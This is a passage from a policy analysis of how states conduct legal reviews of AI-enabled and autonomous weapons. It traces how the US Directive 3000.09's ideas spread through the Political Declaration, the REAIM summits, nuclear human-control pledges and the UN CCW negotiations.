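States that review weapons differ widely in how formally they do it. The table compares three of the procedures that Boulanin and Verbruggen described in 2017.

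| | Netherlands | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A working group, then a commission, each by consensus | An independent delegation of legal, medical, military and arms experts | An authorised lawyer, usually in the service that wants the weapon |
| What they review | Anything intended to cause harm or damage | Weapons of all public authorities, including the police, and new military methods | Weapons and weapon systems, but not methods of warfare as such |
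| Force of the result | The defence minister decides, and the decision binds the armed forces | Advisory; the agency can appeal to the government | A legal opinion, which department policy requires before acquisition |
| Conditions on use | Almost every approval carries some | The delegation can urge a new design or limits on use | The lawyer can recommend them but cannot impose them alone |
| Who can read it | Officials who need to know | Anyone can request unclassified records | Mainly the office that wrote it; the records are classified |

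The Dutch record is the best evidence that reviews change conduct. Very few weapons or types of ammunition have passed without conditions, and those conditions go into operating instructions or orders from the chief of defence. The formal record probably understates the effect, because reviewers warn a programme early if they are likely to reject its weapon, and the programme can then withdraw the request or submit a different weapon. Belgium's commission used tests of how non-lethal projectiles affect the human body to recommend guidelines for users, including safe firing distances. Nothing as concrete is publicly known about the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

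Sweden's delegation reviews only two or three weapons a year. The number of American reviews is harder to establish because the United States has no central review body. Lawyers in different services often share reviews and ask one another to concur, but each service must still get its own legal opinion on a weapon it wants, even if another service has already reviewed it.

Governments publish so little about their weapons reviews that outsiders can compare procedures much more easily than they can judge the quality of the reasoning. The ICRC has accepted this limit and presses states to share how they review weapons, but not necessarily what they conclude.

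### Counting the states that review

The usual figure comes from Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, who said in 2016 that 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews, out of 174 that had ratified the Protocol, or roughly one in ten. The true share of parties was slightly lower, because Giacca's examples included the United States, which is not one of the 174. Buchan's 2026 article gives "fewer than 20", but takes the number from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, published in 2019. There seems to be no newer total with a published method.

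Both figures count only states known to review new weapons, so they would miss a ministry that does so without publicising it. Boulanin and Verbruggen used a more reliable method, a questionnaire to the responsible authorities, but they used it to describe nine countries, not to estimate a total. The number has probably risen a little since, as Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most parties to the treaty would still have no known procedure for the reviews it requires.

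Many of the rest rely on manufacturers' information or on other countries' reviews, according to Giacca. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews says a state that buys a weapon must do its own review. The buyer may have different treaty obligations, or plan to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered. Britain reviews foreign equipment even when another country's forces already use it. But a small ministry with no weapons lawyers may have little choice but to rely on others, and the United States can pass on some information from its reviews when it exports a system. American reviews may therefore influence what other countries accept as lawful, even if those countries don't copy the American procedure.

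Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at about a third of states. More than a third ratified the requirement for legal review long ago, but far fewer are known to have a review procedure. The states that have described their reviews include major arms producers, such as the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden, so the practice is more important than their number suggests. But most are European or English-speaking, and their example has not been enough to persuade the others to follow.

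### Does customary law require review?

If review were a duty under customary international law, it would bind the United States, Israel and the other states outside the Protocol. The simplest argument for such a duty is that no state may use an illegal weapon, and a state can hardly obey that rule without checking its weapons. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, says the duty to check "flows logically" from the rule. This argument gives every state a good reason to conduct reviews, but it does not quite establish a legal duty, because a government that reviewed nothing and happened to buy only lawful weapons would have been reckless but would not have broken the rule.

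A second argument relies on how many states have joined the treaty. International courts have sometimes held that very wide participation in a treaty can help create a parallel customary rule. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, their conduct may show only that they are complying with it, so the best evidence of custom has to come from the few states outside it. This difficulty is called the Baxter paradox, after the lawyer Richard Baxter. Most parties to this treaty do not even appear to comply with it, and Buchan reports that only the United States and Israel, among the states outside it, are known to review weapons.

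Neither the United States nor Israel accepts that it is legally required to review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but notes that Article 36 does not bind Israel. American practice is among the oldest in the world, but it is weak evidence of customary law because the government does not accept review as a legal duty.

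The ICRC relies on a different rule, the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, the part of international law that governs the conduct of war. That duty is also part of customary law, and the United States is a party to the Conventions. Buchan agrees that it requires states to review a weapon before they field it, but thinks this review duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It would not apply while a state is studying or developing a weapon, and it would cover only humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 also covers human rights and environmental law.

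Buchan's position seems the most defensible. It is plausible that every state must check a weapon before sending it to war, but the case that Article 36 as a whole has become customary law is weak. On that view, the Pentagon could abolish its early reviews without breaking international law, but it would find it harder to justify fielding a weapon that no lawyer had examined.

### What AI does to a review

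A reviewer can test a new bullet and expect it to behave in much the same way next year or in another country. Weapons that use machine learning are less likely to stay consistent across time and place. Even developers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, produced a particular output. Buchan points out that a system could do very well at telling soldiers from civilians in tests and still leave the reviewer unsure whether this was "more luck than judgement". An enemy may also tamper with a system or alter how things look to it. Changing the appearance of a school bus, for instance, might make a weapon treat it as a military vehicle.

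**Performance depends on the setting.** Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders, but the checklist is reliable only for the conditions the tests covered. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. Its performance may fall in the tropics, even though the training data covered them, and users may not notice.

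If technical experts cannot convince the reviewer that a system is predictable, Buchan suggests using it only for defence, in stable surroundings or under direct human control throughout. If none of those restrictions would work, the state should not field it. A legal review could therefore set a stricter rule for one weapon than the state's general policy does. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, but a lawyer might conclude that a particular weapon is lawful only with one. In the American system, someone else would then have to turn that advice into an order.

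**The system changes after approval.** States agree that a modified weapon may need a new review, but not on how large the modification must be. Under Buchan's test, a new review is needed if the change is material. Altering defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would be material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The test resembles the one for repeating the senior review. Britain's published policy is stricter, because any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Australia's 2024 guide goes further for autonomous weapons, extending legal review across their whole life, including their time in service.

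Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary. That seems right for a model that engineers freeze before deployment, because each update is a separate decision that someone can send to a lawyer. It is less convincing for a system that keeps learning in the field, which could change materially without anyone deciding to change it. Only regular monitoring would show that such a system needed a new review. Even a frozen model can become less accurate as the enemy's equipment and tactics change. Australia's approach would catch these problems sooner, but it requires engineers and lawyers to follow a weapon for years, and most states are not known to review weapons even once.

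**The software may not count as a weapon.** Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket, predicts where it will land, and decides whether to intercept it. Buchan treats the entire chain as one weapon system, which clearly needs review. Lavender, another Israeli system, is harder to classify. It combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as possible targets. Analysts then check the names, and officers decide whom to attack. A companion system called Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and another, Where's Daddy?, tracks people to their homes.

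None of these systems fires a weapon, and people make the final decisions, but Buchan argues that all three are "means of warfare", a category that covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. They would therefore need review under Article 36, unlike software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Norway's rules already call for a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, and the German definition of a means of warfare seems broad enough to include a program like Lavender.

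The American requirement is narrower. It covers weapons and weapon systems, and the Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. Software that recommends targets could fall outside that definition, and may also fall outside Directive 3000.09. Military lawyers may well advise on such software, but neither rule clearly requires the department to consult them before buying it.

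### Recent guidance and practice

In September 2024 the ICRC was still updating its 2006 guide, partly to deal with new technologies. Australia has done much of the practical organising, holding expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts spent the first day in Geneva presenting their national procedures, according to the meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 also commits the country to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapons.

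Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, propose borrowing from reviews of cyber weapons, where lawyers have already had to decide which software to review and when a changing tool needs another review. In July 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute publicised a set of scenarios that states can use to compare, without disclosing secrets, how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons (TRANSCEND Media Service's *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*). None of this advice or voluntary exchange obliges a state to set up a review procedure.

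The UN talks on autonomous weapons may have done more to encourage new procedures. In 2019 participating states endorsed a principle that closely follows Article 36 but refers to each state's own obligations, so that states outside the treaty could accept it. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland who has attended the talks, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* that Estonia and Finland formalised their reviews during the talks, and that France issued instructions for its own. Liivoja does not claim that the talks caused this, but the timing suggests they may have contributed, since the treaty duty had existed for decades.

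Campaigners have been wary of this enthusiasm for legal review. The group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, welcomed better reviews but argued that they were not enough to deal with autonomous weapons. In the early talks, the governments that praised legal review most were also the most opposed to new binding rules, so review looked like a substitute for such rules. Liivoja thinks states need not choose between the two, because reviewers check a weapon against whatever law the state has accepted, which would include any future treaty it joined. If governments agreed on a minimum of human control, officials in each country would have to check every new weapon against it, and most countries have no known procedure for doing so.

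## How the directive's rules entered political declarations

A treaty required other governments to conduct legal reviews but not senior reviews, so the United States tried to spread the idea of senior review through soft law. On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, the State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

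Shawn Steene helped develop the Declaration while advising on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's policy office. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the Declaration paragraph by paragraph and link it to the directive. They give the directive's two senior reviews as examples of the oversight the Declaration calls for, and trace the Declaration's clause on bias to the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles. Their commentary is an American interpretation, however, and the other endorsers never agreed to it.

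### What the Declaration kept, softened and dropped

The final text, from November 2023, contains ten measures. The table sets the main ones beside the Pentagon's own rules.

| | Pentagon rules | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons only | All military AI |
| Legal review | Preliminary review before development, completed review before fielding | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
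| Senior officials | Three named officials approve before development, and three before fielding | Senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" high-consequence uses |
| Human judgment | Appropriate levels over the use of force | Trained staff make "context-informed judgments" about using a system |
| Testing | Realistic tests, including against an adversary | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing throughout a system's life |
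| Switching off | People can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Kept, as an example of a safeguard |
| Audit | Staff can audit methods, data and documentation | Kept, in similar words |
| Limits on an attack | Time, area and other limits that commanders set | None |

Most of this comes from the Ethical Principles rather than the directive's own rules. Each of the five principles has a recognisable counterpart among the ten measures. Many likely endorsers had already accepted such language when NATO adopted very similar principles in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the Declaration as "internationalizing" the Pentagon's and NATO's texts.

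The Declaration reduced the directive's most distinctive requirement, a two-stage senior review, to the sentence about senior officials. In the United States, a refusal at either stage would stop the small drone described earlier, which searches for enemy tanks. A government that endorsed the Declaration could claim to be overseeing the same drone if a minister received a briefing on it once a year, and it would be hard to identify when that government had broken its promise.

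In the Declaration, legal review became one option among several. Steene and Jenks write that training in the law of war and systems for reporting violations could also qualify. A government with no review procedure can therefore endorse the Declaration, which made endorsement easier for most governments, since they have no known procedure. The Declaration doesn't change any state's legal obligations, so parties to Additional Protocol I must still conduct reviews under Article 36.

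The Declaration covers more than the directive it draws on. Software that recommends targets may fall outside the directive, but it is surely a high-consequence use of military AI, so under the Declaration senior officials should oversee it. This wide scope makes the measures vague, because they have to suit missiles as well as payroll and promotion software, which Steene and Jenks confirm is also covered.

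### From February to November 2023

The United States published the first version of the declaration, which had twelve measures, with no other public supporters. An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty.

This version already omitted the named approvers and the two stages of approval, so they were not lost in the later negotiations. American officials had reduced the procedure to oversight by "senior officials" before any other government signed. This was probably sensible if they wanted many signatures, because few ministries have an equivalent of the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many have no autonomous weapons to approve.

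Diplomats spent the next nine months haggling mostly over single words, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). The February text, as quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems, called for "effective steps" to keep military AI lawful, and the negotiators changed this to "appropriate steps". The Pentagon's "deliberate steps" against unintended bias became "proactive steps". Depp read this as meaning that states should fix bias before it becomes apparent. A simpler explanation for the change is that "proactive steps" is NATO's phrase, and more than half of the endorsers were European. The negotiators also added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

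The February version of the Declaration contained the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported, but the November version omitted it. The phrase was already contentious at the UN, where many states preferred "meaningful human control", and removing it may have made the Declaration easier for them to accept. Austria, for example, proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2018 but later endorsed the Declaration and agreed to help run its follow-up work.

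The other provision dropped was a pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that American officials had concluded from talks with allies that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp gives a more specific reason, which is that many states without nuclear weapons thought agreeing to limits on how others use them would make the weapons seem legitimate.

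### Who endorsed it, and what they did next

Endorsement is a political act that requires no ratification. A government publicly declares its support. The State Department kept the list of endorsers. Endorsers promise to carry out the ten measures, keep discussing them with one another, promote them to other governments, and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each government decides what information is appropriate. The text provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties.

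Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The total soon reached 47, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* for the Pentagon's news service. Su and colleagues put it at 58 in November 2024, about 30 per cent of the UN's members. This is just short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink place most tipping points.

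Which countries have not endorsed the Declaration matters more than how many have. China and Russia never endorsed it, and India, Israel and Pakistan had not done so by March 2024. The early supporters included Britain, Japan and Australia, whose armed forces matter for a rule about military AI, but also Libya and the Dominican Republic. Depp warned that an agreement among governments that already think alike only records an existing norm, and urged the United States to concentrate on undecided countries.

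In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a follow-up meeting, and the endorsers planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Endorsers also presented their exchanges of expertise and good practice at a UN side event. A procedure might have spread from one ministry to another through this kind of professional contact.

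But the process lasted only about a year. It stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The new administration has not disowned the Pentagon policies behind the Declaration. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the United States voted that autumn against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats took credit for the world's first military policy on autonomy in weapons and its first ethical principles for military AI. They also welcomed engagement outside the UN with other countries, but did not mention the Declaration, which would have been an obvious example.

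The other endorsers can keep their promises without American permission and don't have to renew their endorsements, but they have lost the government that organised the meetings. Just Security suggested that a separate series of summits might take over some of the practical work.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The State Department announced its Declaration there. Companies, academics and campaigners attend these summits alongside governments, but only governments endorse the final text.

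In The Hague, 57 governments agreed on a Call to Action. They included the United States and China, but not Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Notably, Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. The signatories promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to write national strategies and principles on military AI. None of this required a government to change its weapons, which may be why the United States and China could both sign.

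The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a twenty-point Blueprint for Action. It encouraged states to adopt national standards, policies and laws, and it included the nuclear pledge that the negotiators had removed from the Declaration. More than 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint. China attended but refused to endorse it, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security.

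The organisers of the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, wanted a more practical text. The Pathways to Action, published by REAIM (2026), calls for legal reviews of weapons and methods of warfare that use AI, "consistent with applicable international legal obligations". It says armed forces should test systems for defined uses, train operators before deployment, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. It also encourages each government to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. This is the closest any of these declarations comes to naming an official to approve weapons, but the officer would coordinate policy and have no power to stop a weapon.

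The Pathways calls for an "appropriate" nature and degree of human involvement in decision-support systems, taking into account the setting, the task, the technology and the people using it. This closely resembles the US view that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The idea may have come from the United States and remained after it stopped supporting the summits, but negotiators with incompatible positions could easily have settled on the word "appropriate" without borrowing it.

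Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later grew to 45. It includes Pakistan, as well as Norway and the Philippines, both of which Depp had singled out as priorities for the American Declaration.

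| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Governments endorsing | 57 | More than 60 | 35, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |

Delegates gave Waldersee several reasons for the drop. Some governments were uncertain about their future relations with Washington and hesitated to sign joint statements of any kind. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said states faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

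Afina's reason is the most discouraging for the spread of a procedure like the senior review by declaration, because it suggests that governments stop signing once a text begins to resemble a rule they could break. The evidence for this is limited, because the United States withdrew its support in the same period that the text became more concrete. It is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research school, suggests that a fourth summit should concentrate on carrying out the existing documents instead of producing new ones.

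### The nuclear pledge

The pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which the Declaration's negotiators found too difficult, has since become the clearest case of a rival accepting a standard the United States had promoted. The pledge did not come from Directive 3000.09, and it was not purely American. In January 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain made an early promise of this kind in June 2022, when its defence AI strategy guaranteed "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

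That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration made its human-in-the-loop promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of national nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out this sequence. Because the joint paper came first, the matching statements are better evidence that the allies coordinated than that Britain and France copied an American policy.

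In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called the pledge "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. The Seoul Blueprint repeated the three allies' wording that September, but China declined to endorse the document.

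Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quoted words come from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's foreign ministry published the same commitment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

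The Lima wording is narrower than the allies'. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports incoming missiles, no officer checks the report, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch. The launch is consistent with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision, but not with the joint paper, which also requires human involvement in informing the decision. This difference may help explain why China accepted in November something close to what it had refused in September. The bilateral setting may also have made it easier, since Xi was making a joint statement with Biden rather than endorsing a text that others had written.

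The Lima statement left most practical questions open. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The president in the example would have had the authority to disregard the assessment, but probably not the time.

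### Agreement without verification

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, the critical states for a rule about nuclear weapons, have now endorsed some version of human control. Only Israel and North Korea are missing from the Arms Control Association's survey. Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan also supports the principle and endorsed the Seoul Blueprint.

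The American commitment has also survived a change of administration, unlike the Declaration's working groups. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. By then, Congress had put a version of the principle into a defence statute, so the executive could not cancel it by rewriting a policy document.

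Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, which weakens this evidence. A president who lets software decide on a launch gives up the most consequential power of the office. Some of the seven would probably have reached the same position without American encouragement. China is the best example of American influence, because the United States publicly asked for the statement, China first refused a broader version, and Xi then agreed to a narrower one with the American president.

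None of these texts provides a way to check compliance. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret systems any state has, and a foreign inspector who saw an operator at a console would not know whether that person ever questioned the software. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The Declaration and the REAIM texts also lack a way to check compliance, but they encourage governments to publish or share some information about their procedures.

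The nuclear powers have resisted attempts to turn their separate promises into a common standard. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming the principle. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.

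Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits. In the same speech, recorded in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they repeated their own commitment to human control. These positions can be compatible because a state that makes its own promise can choose the wording and interpret it later. It would lose some of that freedom if it accepted a standard written by governments without nuclear weapons.

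After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this covers far more than nuclear weapons. If "involved" means that a person must approve each attack, it is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, but if it means only that a person must authorise the operation, the directive already requires roughly that. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. They could discuss it through the AI safety channel that the two leaders had agreed in September to set up.

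## How the US wording fared in the United Nations talks

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, any participating government can block the adoption of a text. China and Russia had no such power over the American political declaration, which they declined to endorse. The United States has promoted the vocabulary of Directive 3000.09 in the talks since 2017. China, India, Israel and Russia also take part, so any wording adopted there has the consent of most of the critical states, which none of the declarations had.

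### A forum where one objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single formal objection blocks a proposal.

Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group consists of government delegations and adopts its reports by consensus, a rule that critics blame for its slow pace. The parties' five-yearly review conference ended in 2021 without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who speaks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Fortune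 (2021) that this was "a complete failure".

Two years later the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Governments that wanted a treaty could regard the elements as a first draft, while those that opposed one could regard them as voluntary guidelines. The group then met formally for thirty days over three years. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

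### From "human judgment" to "human-machine interaction"

In November 2017 the United States explained the Pentagon's policy to the experts in a paper called *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which is also the directive's title. It also submitted to the talks the 2018 paper in which it called "appropriate" a flexible term. There it argued that the main question was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, not how directly a person controls them. These papers document a link between the directive and the talks, but they show only that the other delegations had received the American wording.

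The standard for the human role changed at each later stage.

| | Phrase | Who resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 and the American papers | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | States and campaigners that wanted a standard of control |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" | Adopted by consensus |
| Negotiating text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Israel and others, who thought it implied continuous control |
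| Experts' report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Norway, Pakistan, China and Sri Lanka, who preferred the previous order |

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 were the talks' first substantial agreement. The experts had drawn up ten of them in 2018, and the one they added in 2019 concerned the human role. Under this principle, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that states use these weapons lawfully, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon. The term favoured neither "judgment" nor "control", which is presumably why it appealed to the experts. But the US already held that the human role varies with the context. The same year's report also called human judgment essential to lawful use, so the American term entered an agreed text, though without "appropriate levels".

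The United States and allies including Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan later submitted a full set of draft articles, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles' title refers to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law", so they would prohibit weapons and uses that existing law already forbids, and would set out what states should do to comply. Pakistan submitted a rival paper the same year, on elements of an "international legal instrument". States in the talks have been divided ever since over whether to explain existing law or add to it.

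### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, in a response to British policy on autonomous weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what would make that control more than nominal. A person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, for instance, would not be exercising meaningful control. Many delegations adopted the phrase. Belgium's delegation told the experts in 2026 that meaningful human control had been the starting position for it and many others.

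The phrase does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack. The ICRC, which calls for meaningful human control, told the same session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not always require direct control over the weapon. On this view, a commander could lawfully launch an autonomous weapon by limiting where, when and against what it operates.

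Supporters of a treaty would, however, prohibit some weapons that the American standard allows. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that most want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and that many also want to ban those that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for two such rules. One would forbid autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

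The small drone that searches for enemy tanks might satisfy both rules. A version that searched for people carrying rifles would break the first rule, and one that searched for civilian buses carrying troops would break the second. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials could review and approve either version.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because the weapon would have to recognise civilians as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. For weapons aimed at objects, its concern is that a target's status can change before the weapon strikes. A bus carrying soldiers is a military target but may be a civilian vehicle again by then, whereas a tank remains a military target. The United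 States can answer that a weapon unable to make these distinctions would fail legal review. The ICRC's rules would settle the question in advance for all states instead of leaving it to each state's reviewers.

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to start negotiations. Their statement, delivered by Brazil, called the chair's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. The draft no longer contained the phrase "meaningful human control", so the 42 had shown that they would rather negotiate from a compromise than hold out for their preferred wording. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that by September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its members.

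### What the negotiating text shares with the directive

In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one able to "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator stepping in. The directive's phrase is "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording is obviously similar, but this doesn't prove that it came from the directive, because the ICRC and others had long used similar definitions.

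A more peculiar similarity emerged on 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks. The final definition distinguished a class of possible targets from a "specific group of targets", and delegations asked what the second phrase meant. In den Bosch read an explanation into the record, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation". If they choose only a category and leave the system to find targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

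The Pentagon had made almost exactly this distinction in its 2023 definition of "specific target group", including the example of a formation and the exclusion of general classes. The small drone looking for any tank of one model is autonomous under both texts. In den Bosch did not attribute the distinction to any government, so there is no documented link for this phrase. Still, a shared term with the same kind of example and the same exclusion is much stronger evidence of borrowing than the word "engage".

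The two definitions differ over how to classify a weapon that its owner deliberately restrains. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how the Pentagon intends to use them. According to in den Bosch, the UN definition depends only on what a system can do, and the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on purpose or primary function. If Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, it would count as autonomous under the UN definition even if its operators always chose the targets, while the Pentagon could call it semi-autonomous. Outsiders would find the UN test easier to apply because they would not need to know a military's operating procedures.

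Other passages of the December text also resemble the directive. They call for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training, partly to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", a term the directive defines and uses throughout. They also call for realistic testing, legal reviews, and limits on a weapon's targets, duration and geographical scope. Not every match shows American influence, since the ICRC had also advocated such limits and competent armies train their operators anyway. The text calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" but, unlike the directive with its senior review, does not require anyone in that chain to approve a weapon before development or fielding.

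The December text went further than the directive in a few places. One passage would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. The American delegation said in September 2026 that it still found this passage problematic in practice and in law. Another passage would have told states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. The chair, In den Bosch, deleted it during the final week. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

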